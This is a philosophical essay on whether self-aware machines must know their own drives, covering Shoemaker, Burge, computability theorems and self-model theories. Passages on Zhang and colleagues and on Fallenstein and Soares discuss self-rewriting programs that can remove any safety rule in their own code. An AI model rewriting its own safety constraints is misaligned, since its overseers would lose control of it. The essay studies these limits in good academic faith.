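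Byrne and Paul suspect that Shoemaker may have described only a way of faking self-knowledge. Fricke raises the same worry about a later version of the argument, which Shoemaker himself called "zany". In that version a person reasons roughly as follows. It is raining, so it will be useful to act accordingly. Acting accordingly includes showing other people that one believes it, because people who share the belief will cooperate. So one should say "I believe that it is raining." Fricke points out that this conclusion is about what to say, so someone could accept it without forming any belief about their own beliefs.

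Fricke also doubts that acting on an assumption always means acting as if one believes it. A hospital may isolate a patient on the assumption that she has Ebola, even though the doctors say they have not yet formed a belief either way. Fricke concedes that Shoemaker might avoid this objection with more careful wording, since his reasoner starts from something true, but the worry about faking would remain.

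Shoemaker's defenders deny that he inferred a mind from behaviour alone. According to Parrott, Shoemaker's argument is that George's rationality is enough to take him from what he regards as true to actions that make sense in light of it, which often include saying what he believes. Barnett reports in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox* that Shoemaker also had an evolutionary answer. He argued that natural selection produced people's capacity for self-knowledge. If self-blind people would behave exactly as other people do, the capacity would bring no reproductive advantage, and nobody could explain why it evolved.

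This answer makes it more plausible that rationality and self-knowledge go together in people, but it doesn't show that they must. *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) considers a similar evolutionary argument about perceptual experience and remarks that evolutionary questions matter little to whether something is conceptually possible. The answer also doesn't carry over easily to machines, because their makers can give them the right verbal habits directly. A program trained on human conversation would rarely say "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining", because people rarely say it.

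Byrne and Paul add that George's method might be a backup. People with red-green colour blindness rely on other cues to use the words "red" and "green" much as everyone else does. Most of them don't realise they are colour-blind until they take a special test, and nobody discovered the condition until 1798. Just as their success does not show that ordinary people lack colour vision, George's success would not show that ordinary people lack an inner sense.

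### Saying the absurd sentence and believing it

Many philosophers think Moore's paradox applies to belief as well as speech. If it is irrational to believe "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining", then perhaps a rational person cannot be wrong about what they believe. Barnett thinks this argument confuses two things, and uses an exam to distinguish them.

Sadie is taking a true-or-false exam. She gets a small bonus for marking a true statement as true and a heavy penalty for marking a false one as true. The first statement is "It will rain, but Sadie does not believe that it will." Suppose she is self-blind and has good evidence for both halves, perhaps a reliable forecast and her own habit of leaving her raincoat at home. She still should not mark the statement as true, because doing so would be evidence that she believes it will rain, and if she does, the second half is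 false.

A thought experiment about a button that kills every psychopath when pressed works the same way. Paul would like to be rid of psychopaths and is fairly confident that he is not one, but he is certain that only a psychopath would press the button. So if he finds himself about to press it, he has reason to think that it will kill him. Barnett concludes that asserting Moore's sentence, like pressing the button, is irrational because the act undermines itself. That explains why George keeps quiet, even if he could rationally believe the sentence.

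If Barnett is right, George's careful speech is poor evidence that he knows his own mind. A rational agent can avoid a statement because of what making it would reveal, even with no introspective access at all. Shoemaker's argument would then have to rest on what happens when a rational creature changes its mind.

### Changing one's mind

A second argument of Shoemaker's does not depend on what anybody says. MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), a handout from the seminar for which Byrne and Paul wrote their notes, puts it in three steps:

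1. A creature with normal human rationality revises its attitudes in response to new experience, in ways that make them more consistent and coherent.
2. Removing inconsistencies in a rational way requires knowledge of one's attitudes.
3. So a rational creature cannot be self-blind.

Suppose a traveller believes that her train leaves at nine, and that if it does, the platform will be crowded by ten to nine. At ten to nine she finds the platform empty. Shoemaker thought that to see she has a problem, she must recognise both that these three propositions cannot all be true and that she believes them, or at least has some reason to. Many sets of propositions are inconsistent, and most of them don't concern her. Without any idea of her own beliefs, she would have to conclude that the facts themselves were inconsistent.

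Fricke replies that the traveller only needs to notice that there are good reasons to accept each proposition and that the propositions cannot all be true. These thoughts are about timetables and platforms, and they are enough for her to realise that something is wrong. Simpler changes of mind need even less. If she expects to find a key in a drawer and sees that it is not there, the old belief disappears. A dog that hears its food bag rustle and then gets no food does not conclude that reality contradicts itself, and it can stop expecting food without knowing its own beliefs.

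Shoemaker accepted that some revision happens automatically, but insisted that in other cases the person has to investigate which belief is wrong by running experiments or collecting data. He held that such behaviour makes sense only if the person knows what they believe. The traveller, for example, might check the timetable because she suspects she has the time wrong. Fricke agrees that scientists rely on knowledge of their own aims and assumptions, but points out that they keep it in notes and publications. Other people can read those, so this isn't knowledge that only the scientists could have.

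I think Shoemaker's argument supports a need for some self-representation here. To find out which of its assumptions has failed, a machine needs some record of what it has assumed, or it will have nowhere to start. But a list in a file would be enough, and the machine could consult it as an engineer would.

The inner-sense theory can also accommodate the argument. David Armstrong, who defended that theory, agreed that purposeful thinking requires awareness of one's current mental state. He attributed this awareness to "a self-scanning process in the brain". Gertler points out in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* that Armstrong can accept that every rational creature is capable of self-knowledge, because he can say that a creature without a working self-scanner does not count as rational. On this view, a clever machine could still lack a self-scanner and be self-blind, but people could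 not call it "rational".

### Critical reasoning

The philosopher Tyler Burge tried to show that self-knowledge from evidence is not good enough for a rational agent. Gertler reconstructs his argument as follows:

1. Rational agents have an obligation to satisfy certain norms, such as the norm that beliefs should fit the evidence.
2. Satisfying some of these norms requires reasoning critically about one's own attitudes.
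3. Nobody can reason critically about their attitudes unless they can know them non-empirically, that is, in a way that does not rest on evidence about themselves or on a merely reliable process of detection.
4. So rational agents can meet their obligations only if they can know their attitudes non-empirically.
5. If someone has an obligation to do something, they can do it.
6. So rational agents can know their attitudes non-empirically.

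If this argument works, it answers Kind, because knowledge drawn from third-person evidence would not allow George to reason critically. Burge supports the third premise with the example of a juror who knows that he believes the defendant is guilty. The juror reviews the case and realises that the evidence is weak, but he still holds the belief and has to ask himself how to get rid of it. Burge says this is not critical reasoning, because in critical reasoning, recognising that a belief lacks support removes it immediately. He thinks the juror's belief survives because the juror knows it only as an observer, much as he might know the belief of the person sitting next to him.

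Parrott gives a similar reason for thinking that a rational agent needs more than an observer's knowledge of itself. Someone might realise that they believe their neighbourhood is unsafe because they keep checking the locks and glancing over their shoulder. This behaviour is good evidence that they hold the belief but no evidence that the neighbourhood is unsafe, so it leaves open whether they have any good reason for the belief. Parrott accepts that people sometimes learn about their beliefs in this way, but argues that if a rational agent always did, its beliefs would be too remote from its sense of the reasons for them.

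Gertler adds a second juror to Burge's example. Both jurors learn of their belief by the same empirical method. Each imagines the defendant, notices that the man he imagines seems guilty, and infers that he believes the defendant is guilty. Both then realise that the evidence is weak. One juror's belief disappears at once, but the other gets rid of his only by repeatedly imagining the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime. Since both learned of their beliefs by the same method, the method cannot explain this difference. The difference lies in how directly each juror's reasons act on his belief.

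Gertler compares this to the experience of Sebastian Gallegos, a US Marine corporal who lost an arm in Afghanistan. Before his injury, seeing a superior officer would have been enough to make him salute. With his prosthetic arm, he first had to think about flexing a biceps he no longer had. With enough practice, he might be able to salute without that step again. Gertler claims to have shown only that critical reasoning is compatible with the rival to Burge's view of self-knowledge, not that Burge's view is false.

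I find this reply convincing. A mind's ability to revise its beliefs directly in response to reasons is separate from its ability to know what those beliefs are, and engineers could presumably build a machine with either one alone. A program that drops a belief as soon as the evidence for it fails does not need a first-person way of knowing that it held the belief.

Burge also argued that a reasoner needs the concept "I" to understand its own reasoning. Someone who finds a mistake in another person's belief has to persuade that person, but they can change their own mistaken belief directly. On his view, "I" marks the beliefs that call for immediate change. In *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, Roelofs responds by imagining a future couple, Alfie and Bettie, whose neural implants make each automatically aware of the gist of the other's evidence. Each can also change the other's beliefs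 directly, though a new belief lasts only if the person who receives it remains satisfied with the support for it. Roelofs argues that they could reason critically while thinking only in terms of "we", without knowing which of the two they were.

Despite the paper's title, Alfie and Bettie are self-aware, since they still know what "we" believe and intend. Their example shows that the self in question need not be a single body or brain, which Roelofs notes could matter for designing artificial intelligences whose boundaries are more fluid than those between people. It does not show that rationality can do without self-representation. Roelofs mentions the philosopher Derek Parfit's more radical proposal that rational agents might use no first-person concepts at all, but does not argue for it.

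### Rationality as the source of the link

Philosophers who agree with Shoemaker that self-blindness is impossible disagree about why. In his view, the belief that one believes it is raining contains the belief that it is raining. A rational person who believes it is raining and has the right concepts needs nothing more to believe that they believe it. The guide describes one way this could work in a brain, in which a single physical state is at the core of both beliefs and the belief about oneself also depends on additional connections.

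Parrott is inclined to agree that self-blindness is impossible, and grants it for the sake of argument, but rejects this explanation. Two states can be distinct even if a certain kind of creature cannot have one without being able to form the other. The necessity may come from the nature of rational creatures rather than the nature of belief. On Parrott's account, a rational person has a standing disposition to form true beliefs about their own attitudes, and tiredness or distraction can interfere with it. This makes ordinary mistakes easier to explain than they are for Shoemaker, who can allow for them but needs a more complicated account.

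This dispute matters less for machines than for a theory of belief, because on either account a fully rational machine with the concept of belief would have first-person access to some of its beliefs. Parrott's account is easier to defend, since it does not require a belief and the knowledge of it to be parts of one state.

In *Rationality and Acquaintance in Theories of Introspection*, Stoljar also treats introspection as a principle of rationality, alongside the principle of avoiding contradictions. An agent that follows this principle and is in a conscious state will typically believe that it is in that state. The principle holds only other things being equal, and only if the agent has an interest in whether it is in the state, can form the belief, and has no overwhelming evidence against it.

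Stoljar thinks that Shoemaker needs a principle like this because the usual principles of rationality allow someone to consciously see a fox, have no contradictory beliefs, and act sensibly on their desires without believing that they see a fox. This is a weakness in Shoemaker's argument, and Stoljar repairs it by making introspection a requirement of rationality. A rational machine will then introspect, but it no longer follows that a generally intelligent machine will be rational in this sense. A machine might learn quickly, prove theorems and run a company without following the extra principle.

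### How far the argument reaches

Even if Shoemaker's argument succeeds, it proves less about drives than a defender of introspective access needs. A self-blind creature lacks introspective access to a whole kind of mental state. Parrott remarks that everyone lacks first-person access to some of their beliefs some of the time, and that this makes nobody self-blind. One of Parrott's examples is a person who believes that degrees from their own university are far superior to others but would not discover this belief even by considering the question carefully. So if self-blindness is impossible, a rational machine must have some access to its beliefs, but it could still be unaware of an important one.

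The arguments are also limited to states that respond to reasons. Parrott discusses only attitudes that are sensitive to a person's judgments, which excludes implicit attitudes. According to Gertler, philosophers on Burge's side accept that some beliefs and intentions are insensitive to reasons, and that people may be able to know these only by observation. That is a large concession, because a drive may be insensitive to what the system judges to be true or good.

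Shoemaker meant his argument to cover desires as well as beliefs, but MIT's handout raises the question of whether desires and intentions have their own versions of Moore's paradox. Asking someone to close the window and adding that you do not want them to is certainly odd. But a tired person can sensibly say that going for a run would be best and that they do not want to go. George can find out whether he believes it is raining by considering whether it is raining, but he cannot find out whether he wants to run by considering whether running would be good for him.

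Sartre's example of a gambler who has decided to quit, which Gertler discusses, shows the gap between judging and wanting even more clearly. When the gambler says "I will quit" as a commitment rather than a prediction, he speaks from his reasons, and he may well learn what he intends by doing so. But he can't learn from his reasons how strongly he still wants to gamble. To find that out, he may have to notice how he feels when he passes a casino, or count the times he has broken the same promise.

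Access to a belief would not reveal what caused it, either. Parrott says that a rational person who ascribes a belief to themselves is committed to there being some good reason for it, but may have forgotten the reason or be unable to state it. Burge himself wrote that "much of our reasoning is blind, poorly accessible, and unaware." So George could know everything he believes and still be wrong about why he believes it. Experiments suggest that people are often wrong about the causes of their choices.

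It is also unclear how rational the creature has to be. Shoemaker asked only for normal rationality, but George must never make a mistake if he is to go undetected, and Barnett reads the argument as being about an ideally rational agent. The strictest version of the requirement, on which a rational agent knows about every belief it has, faces a problem because each piece of self-knowledge involves a further belief that the agent would also have to know about. Barnett doesn't regard this as decisive, since other proposed requirements of rationality, such as believing everything that follows from one's beliefs, are just as demanding. But no actual person or machine could fully meet these requirements.

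A defender might reply that all of an ideally rational machine's drives would respond to its judgment, so it could have first-person knowledge of everything that influenced its behavior. That may be true, but it makes the conclusion depend on how the machine is built. A machine can reason extremely well about the world while some part of it, shaped by training, influences its behavior independently of that reasoning.

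If the courier robot is asked whether it believes bridges are unsafe, it can think about bridges, conclude that they are unsafe, and truthfully report that belief. But its aversion to shaking is not a conclusion, and no argument about the safety of bridges would change the planner's scores. The robot could therefore meet both Shoemaker's and Burge's requirements and still not know why it turned round on Tuesday.

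## What mathematics says about a program that studies itself

A proof that some drives stay hidden from every machine that has them would refute the claim that self-aware machines must come to know all their drives. Several famous theorems about self-reference might seem to provide one, but mathematics also shows that a program can have more access to itself than one might expect.

### A program that contains its own text

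It can seem impossible for a program to print its own full text. The program would have to contain that text, plus an instruction to print it, plus the text of that instruction, and so on. This line of the programming language Python avoids the regress:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The part in quotation marks is a template with a gap, written %r. The final instruction fills the gap with the template itself, including the quotation marks, and turns the double percent sign into a single one. The output is identical to the line above. Programmers call such a program a quine. It works because it uses one piece of text twice, as a pattern to follow and as material to insert. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compares it to the self-reproducing machine that the mathematician John von Neumann designed in the 1940s. That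 machine builds a new machine from a blueprint and then gives it a copy of the blueprint.

A program can also do other things with its own text. This one prints 51, the number of characters it contains:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(len(c %% c))'; print(len(c % c))
```

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can perform any computable task on its own text. Give every program a number, and write φ<sub>e</sub> for whatever program number e computes. His recursion theorem, in a common form, is that for every total computable function f there is a program e such that

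φ<sub>e</sub> ≃ φ<sub>f(e)</sub>

"Total computable" means that some program calculates f and always finishes. The sign ≃ means that two programs behave identically on every input. Let f(x) be a program that performs a chosen task on the text of program x. The theorem provides a program e that behaves like f(e), so e performs the task on its own text.

The proof uses the same trick as the quine. Let d(u) be the program that runs program u on the number u, and then runs the resulting program. Let v be a program that turns any number x into f(d(x)), and let e be d(v). Running e means running v on v, which produces f(d(v)), and then running f(d(v)). Since d(v) is e, this program is f(e), so e behaves exactly like f(e).

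If the chosen task is "simulate this program for at most T steps", the result is a program that simulates itself. Zhang and colleagues note that Cutland, who wrote a textbook on computability, named this program "introspection". The name overstates what the program does, because an engineer with the program's text could run the same simulation and learn the same things. Still, McCarthy's programs could read themselves because designers gave them access to the computer's memory, whereas Kleene's theorem shows that a program can obtain its own text without such access.

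### Reading behaviour off code

Having a program's code is not always enough to work out what the program will do. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. This result, known as Rice's theorem, covers properties such as whether a route planner ever sends a robot across a bridge.

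Kleene's theorem gives a short proof that no procedure can always correctly determine whether a planner ever uses a bridge. If such a procedure existed, we could write a planner that obtains its own text, runs the procedure on it, and does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The planner would never use a bridge if the procedure predicted that it would, and would cross the nearest one if the procedure predicted that it wouldn't. The procedure would therefore be wrong about this planner. The same construction works for any other property of behaviour, provided one program has the property and another lacks it.

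Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to programs that rewrite themselves. For any standard of performance that some programs meet and others don't, no procedure can decide, for every possible new version, whether it meets the standard. Their program avoids this problem by judging a new version only on what it does within a fixed number of steps, which the program can always check by running that version.

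Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but somebody may still find the answer for a particular program. If a planner's code contains a line that deletes every bridge from the map before planning starts, a programmer can see that the planner never uses one. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real robot has finitely many possible states, so an engineer could in principle check them all, but in practice there are far too many.

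Rice's theorem also applies only to what a program does, and a drive depends partly on how the program does it. Two planners could choose identical routes, one by estimating shaking and the other by looking up each trip in a huge table. The theorem doesn't rule out telling them apart, because their code differs.

### Predicting one's own next move

The planner in that proof defeats a procedure for analysing programs. A robot can defeat its own self-predictions in the same way. Suppose that the courier robot has a predictor, a program that takes any robot's code and situation and predicts whether it will turn left or right at the next fork. Somebody installs this algorithm:

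1. Obtain the full text of this algorithm, including the predictor.
2. Ask the predictor which way a robot running this text will turn at the fork.
3. If it answers "left", turn right.
4. If it answers "right", turn left.
5. Stop.

The predictor is wrong if it answers, and if it never answers, the robot waits at the fork forever without a prediction. A more intelligent predictor does not help, because the algorithm would contain it too. Philosophers and mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after the method Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

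Simulation fails for a related reason. To simulate itself up to the fork, the robot must simulate itself running the simulation, which contains another simulation, and so on. If it stops after T steps, the simulated robot may not yet have reached its decision.

An outside engineer can predict the robot better than the robot can predict itself. Once the predictor answers "left", the engineer knows that the robot will turn right, and this prediction stays correct as long as the robot never receives it. So a system can be at a disadvantage in predicting its own behaviour, which is the opposite of what a believer in privileged access would expect. Outside mathematics, prediction can change behaviour less deliberately, as when developers train a language model to predict itself and the training alters what it does.

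The contrarian robot cannot work out which way it will turn, but it can still describe its drive exactly. It could read the rule off lines 3 and 4: "I do the opposite of whatever I predict I will do." A robot that always did what it predicted would predict every turn correctly, but it could not learn from those predictions why it made one instead of another.

A machine may also be unable to tell how far ahead its predictions will stay accurate. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) sketches a proof that an agent that reasons by fixed rules cannot compute this for arbitrary chaotic environments, because it would have to check its predictor at every future time and from every possible starting state. Like Rice's theorem, this result leaves open whether an agent can find the answer for a particular environment, such as one city's streets.

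### Recording one's own state

A machine's code can stay the same while the contents of its memory change at every step. The machine can't keep a complete record of those contents in only part of its memory. A memory of n bits, each either 0 or 1, can be in 2<sup>n</sup> different states. Suppose the machine sets aside m of those bits to record the state of the whole memory. If m is smaller than n, there are fewer possible records than states, so at least two states must share a record. With three bits of memory and two set aside, there are only four possible records for eight states. A complete record would fill the whole memory, leaving no room for anything else, such as a program to read it.

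The argument assumes that every combination of bits can occur. If half the memory always duplicates the other half, one half is a complete record of both. A robot could save its entire state to an external disk, but its state would have changed by the time it finished. The robot and disk together would also form a larger system with no complete record of itself.

Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself alongside anything else, because the copy would have to be shorter than the original. A quine obeys this rule because it stores a template and a method for expanding it, and the full text appears only as output.

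The physical version of the limit is more general. Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer inside a system cannot distinguish all of that system's present states. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system changes. Intuitively, an observer's reading is a physical state of the observer, so two states of the whole system that differ only outside the observer give the same reading.

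Breuer's theorem does not apply to an observer outside the system, so here too an engineer may be able to learn what the robot cannot. But the theorem rules out only an insider's ability to distinguish every state. A thermometer cannot record the position of every molecule in the room, including its own, but it can still show whether the room is warm. Similarly, a robot needs only two bits of memory to record whether its aversion to shaking is weak, moderate or strong.

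### Proving that one's own reasoning is sound

A machine might still hope to prove that whatever it concludes about itself is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that prevents this for any consistent system of formal reasoning that includes basic arithmetic. Write T for the system, and □φ for the statement that T proves φ. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

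So T can prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. The proof depends on a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ":

1. Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. T can reason as follows. Suppose that T proves L. Then T proves what L means, namely that φ holds if T proves L. T can also prove that it proves L. Combining these, T proves φ, and by the assumption in step 1, φ holds.
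3. T has now established that if T proves L, then φ. But that is L, so T has proved L.
4. T can check that it has proved L, and φ follows.

Let φ be a falsehood such as "0 = 1". A machine that could prove "if I prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would, by the theorem, also prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent machine of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares) shows what this means for a machine that can replace itself. The paper describes an agent that takes a safe default action unless it can prove that an alternative is at least as good. The agent considers installing a new version that follows the same rule. Its designers can argue that the new version is safe because it departs from its default only when it has a proof. To use that argument itself, the agent must assume that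 whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same proof system, Löb's theorem rules out that assumption, so the agent cannot approve even an obviously safe rewrite.

Simply giving the agent that trust is worse. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants somebody to press a button but does not care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its next version will either press it or have proved that a later version will. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

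Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial remedies. In the first, an agent uses a strong proof system and gives its successor a slightly weaker one that it can vouch for, but an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. The second is an endless series of systems in which each can trust the next, but only about certain kinds of statements, such as that the AI does not destroy the world up to any given time. They grant that formal proof is not a realistic way for an agent to reason about the physical world, but they expect similar problems in other frameworks. One attempt to use probabilities instead of proofs also had the button problem.

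Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, describes a related trade-off between knowing one's program and knowing that one is truthful. An earlier result by William Reinhardt implies that an idealised machine that knows only truths cannot know both which program it is and that everything it knows is true. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) mentions a common gloss on this result, "a machine cannot know its own code", which seems to contradict Kleene's theorem. Alexander uses Kleene's theorem to construct a truthful machine that knows its own code but does not know that it is truthful. Timothy Carlson had already shown that a machine can know that it is truthful and that it is *some* program, without knowing which.

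Alexander also describes an ordered series of machines in which each knows the exact code of all the others and knows that those below it are truthful. A machine can therefore know both the code and the truthfulness of a lower machine, which could not know both about itself.

None of this makes a machine's reports about its drives false. A courier robot that says "I avoid shaking" can be right and have good evidence without a proof that its reasoning never goes wrong, just as people can.

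### A consistent logic of introspection

A machine that reasons about its own beliefs can contradict itself even if it never tries to prove its reasoning sound. *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) shows this for perfect introspection, in which a machine that believes something also believes that it does, and a machine that does not believe something believes that it doesn't. Such a machine cannot also believe the basic truths of logic and arithmetic, draw the conclusions that follow from its beliefs, and avoid believing both a sentence and its opposite, though each of these requirements sounds reasonable for a well-designed machine.

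Now consider the sentence "The robot does not believe this sentence." Suppose the robot believes it. Then the robot believes that it believes the sentence. But it also accepts what the sentence states, so it believes that it does not believe the sentence. These two beliefs contradict each other, so the robot does not believe the sentence. By perfect introspection, it then believes that it does not believe the sentence. This is what the sentence states, so the robot believes the sentence after all.

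A designer can't simply forbid the robot to discuss itself, because the robot needs to know what it doesn't know. In Bolander's example, a user asks a robot to put a striped block on a dotted one, but somebody added the striped block after the robot had recorded where everything was. The robot should notice that it has no information about the striped block and ask where it is. But this reasoning can lead to a contradiction, because if the robot knows that it knows nothing about the striped block, then it knows something about it.

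Bolander's solution uses a graph of all the sentences in the robot's language, with an arrow from each sentence to every sentence it refers to. A sentence refers to itself if a path of arrows leads from it back to it. Bolander uses the graph to identify a large class of "protected" sentences, and proves that a robot can apply the usual principles about knowledge and belief to all of them without contradiction. The robot can safely think "I know no basic facts about the striped block" or "everything Bill knows about the game, I know", when suitably worded. It can also think that its beliefs within a class of simpler beliefs do not contradict one another, but the unrestricted version, "I have no contradictory beliefs", is not protected.

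Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque had earlier proved consistency for a smaller class of sentences, which includes every sentence that does not mention knowledge or belief. Most descriptions of drives fall into this class. "My planner gives lower scores to routes with more shaking" mentions only routes and scores, and the robot can also believe that it believes this without risk of paradox. The paradoxes can arise when a machine claims to know everything about its own beliefs, which it rarely has to do to understand its motives.

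### Self-reference and language models

Zhang and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a theory of self-improving programs. Their program obtains its own text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and outputs a modified version. They prove that such a program can reach any other program through a finite series of rewrites, with every version before the last still able to examine and rewrite itself. It can therefore rewrite any part of itself, including any safety rule in its code, so they conclude that a rule nobody can remove has to be enforced from outside the program. They also prove that an adapted version of their program is equivalent to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial.

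The proof that every program is within reach does not require the program to understand any of its drives. The program goes through all possible texts in order, accepting each one, until it reaches the target. A robot that did this could change its drives completely while knowing nothing about itself beyond its own text. For example, it could delete its aversion to shaking without ever finding out that it had one.

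Zhang and colleagues also argue for the converse, that a program can modify itself completely and deliberately only if it has an internal description of itself from which it can generate its full text. This holds only if nobody supplies the program with its code from outside. It also assumes that a program changes itself by writing out a complete new version. A program that edits one line of a file in place does not have to reproduce the rest, so the result may not cover every way real software could modify itself.

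The paper's central thesis is a conjecture called the introspection threshold: a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it starts with this kind of self-examining design. The paper adds that current language models do not seem to have reached the threshold. A model's self-description would have to cover its weights, which are far larger than the amount of text it can take in at once, and there is no established evidence that deployed models can inspect or control their own weights. The paper presents this as a judgment about how the models are built, since Kleene's theorem shows only that self-examining programs exist.

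If the conjecture is true, a machine that improves itself indefinitely must be able to obtain and simulate its own code, but it would still have to find its drives in that code.

### Having the code and knowing the drives

A language model uses its weights to produce every word, but its calculations are not about those weights, just as a person uses neurons to think about lunch without thinking about neurons. The model would learn no more about its motives from a complete printout of its weights than the courier robot learned about its own from the number 0.83.

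Bolander distinguishes what a machine knows explicitly, because it has stored the statement, from what it knows only implicitly, because the statement follows from others it has stored. A person who has learned the rules of chess implicitly knows whether White can force a win, since the rules determine the answer, but nobody has worked it out. A machine that holds its own code knows its drives at best implicitly until it works them out.

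Often the code alone does not determine what the drive is. The courier robot's planner gives lower scores to routes with high values of an input that comes from a motion sensor. If a technician replaced the sensor with a microphone, the same code would make the robot avoid noise. So to know what it is avoiding, the robot has to learn about its sensors and surroundings as well as its program. A machine can also know a drive without having any of the code behind it, just as people knew they were hungry long before anyone knew about neurons.

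The claim about self-aware machines requires much less than a complete copy of the machine. A sentence like "I prefer routes that I expect to shake me less, and I will go ten minutes out of my way for one" would be enough. It leaves out nearly everything about the planner and does not predict every turn, but it correctly describes what steers the robot. None of the theorems rules it out, because the robot doesn't need a method that works for every program, a record of its full state, or a proof that it never reasons badly.

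Mathematics does not guarantee that a short, accurate summary of a machine's drives exists. There are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so most possible rankings of a city's routes have no short exact description. A trained route planner is unlikely to be as disorderly as a random ranking, and an approximate summary may be good enough. But if thousands of small influences steer a machine, with no simple pattern among them, any summary short enough to use will leave some out, whether the machine or an engineer writes it.

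## Theories on which every self-model is incomplete

A person or machine can be aware of itself only through some representation of itself, and in practice that representation is far simpler than the person or machine. Several theories of the mind start from this fact and predict what the representation leaves out. According to all of them, a creature could be self-aware and intelligent without any introspective access to the causes of its thoughts. Some of the reasons proposed for this lack of access would apply to any machine, while others depend on how human brains happen to work.

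### Answering questions from a sketch

Minsky (1965), one of the founders of AI research, meant the theory in *Matter, Mind and Models* to cover machines as well as people. He called one thing a model of another for a person if that person can use the first to answer questions that interest them about the second. People consult a model of themselves when asked how tall they are. When asked what kind of thing they are, they need a second, rougher model that describes the first, because the question is about that whole model. Their answer reflects how they represent themselves, which may differ a good deal from how they work.

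Minsky thought the structure of people's self-models explained why they believe their minds are separate from their bodies. It is practical to think about physical objects in one way and about goals and meanings in another, so the self-model has roughly two parts, and people who notice the division report it as a fact about themselves. He explained the belief in free will similarly. People know rules for some of their behaviour but not the rest. They resent the idea that rules control the rest and equally dislike the idea that chance does, so they credit it to a will. They can never say anything definite about this will, because whenever they notice a regularity in it, they reclassify that regularity as behaviour that follows rules.

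He concluded that nobody should be surprised if intelligent machines are as confused and stubborn about such matters as people are. A machine's strong conviction about its own mind would be evidence only about its self-model. So if the courier robot said of some detour, "I simply chose to go that way", it might just be naming a gap in its self-model.

Minsky said little about why the sketch is so crude. In *The attention schema theory*, the neuroscientists Graziano and Webb (2015) propose that it is crude because the brain uses it for control. Engineers have found that a simple model of a complicated system helps control it, and the brain seems to control the body this way. Women who wore feathered hats learned to duck far enough to save the feathers, because their brains had added the hat to their model of the body. When the model is poor, control suffers. People have trouble moving an arm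 accurately, or even holding it still, if it is numb and they cannot see it.

Graziano and Webb propose that the brain also keeps a model of its own attention, the process by which some signals in the brain outcompete others and gain more influence on memory and behaviour. When someone attends to an apple, the brain represents the apple, the person, and a link between them through which the person takes hold of the apple mentally and can act on it. The model leaves out how neurons suppress one another, because the brain has no use for that information. A person who relies on this model will conclude that they have an awareness with no physical workings. Graziano (2019) adds in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious* that a machine with such a model cannot discover by introspection that its claims to be conscious come from computations.

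If the theory is right, people should still be able to attend to things they are not aware of, but with less control. Graziano and Webb's review of the experiments modestly supports this. It finds that people can attend to something without being aware of it, and that in at least some studies they then lose some of their normal control over attention. A more striking example is blindsight, a neurological condition in which patients say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When made to guess about an object there, they do much better than chance, sometimes very much better. So information can influence what people say even when they don't report having it, and a drive might do the same.

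### Why the sketch seems like the real thing

People do not experience their self-models as models. Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, calls a representation transparent when the system using it cannot attend to the earlier stages of processing that produced it. The system then seems to perceive the thing itself. For example, some people who have lost an arm still feel that it is there and that they can move it, even though they know it is gone. Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, suggests that the brain goes on monitoring its commands to the arm and, since no signal from the arm contradicts them, adds the movement to the self-model.

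Metzinger gives two reasons why brains would hide their own processing. First, keeping track of countless neural events would use up time and capacity that an animal needs for other things. Second, a system that modelled itself would also have to model itself doing the modelling, then model that, and so on until it had no resources left. He hypothesizes that transparency evolved partly because it stops this regress. The system treats one representation as the system itself and stops modelling there.

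People cannot attend to the processing, but they can still learn about it from neuroscience. Transparency also comes in degrees. People experience their bodies as simply there, but they usually know that a chain of reasoning is something they produced and might be wrong. Emotions fall in between. A man who trusts a friend experiences trustworthiness as a fact about the friend. If the friend betrays him, he realises that his trust was a mistaken state of his own.

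This suggests how a system could constantly feel the effects of a drive and never recognise it. A transparent drive would look like a fact about the world. The courier robot reports that bridges are unsafe. Because that thought is not about the robot, the robot is not reporting an aversion and misidentifying its object.

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2018) uses similar ideas to explain why a machine might insist that it is conscious. He asks why people think consciousness is so hard to explain, and approaches the question by imagining how to design a robot. Suppose the robot says there is a green object in front of it. If the robot is asked how it knows, it can answer that it is visually representing one. If it is then asked how it knows *that*, it may have nothing to add, because it has no access to the mechanisms involved. It will naturally treat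 its own state as something it knows directly. It may also have no need to represent the long causal chain that connects an object to its camera and then to its decisions, so it will represent one simple relation, "seeing".

In a 1987 article, Chalmers argued that almost any intelligent machine would say it was conscious and be puzzled by the fact. He is more tentative in the later *The Language of Mind*. There he suspects that self-modelling naturally leads a machine to describe itself as conscious, but he leaves open whether the machine would find this puzzling. He does not think that explaining such claims shows consciousness to be an illusion. But if a self-model would produce the claim whether or not the machine had looked inside itself and found something, the claim is poor evidence that it did.

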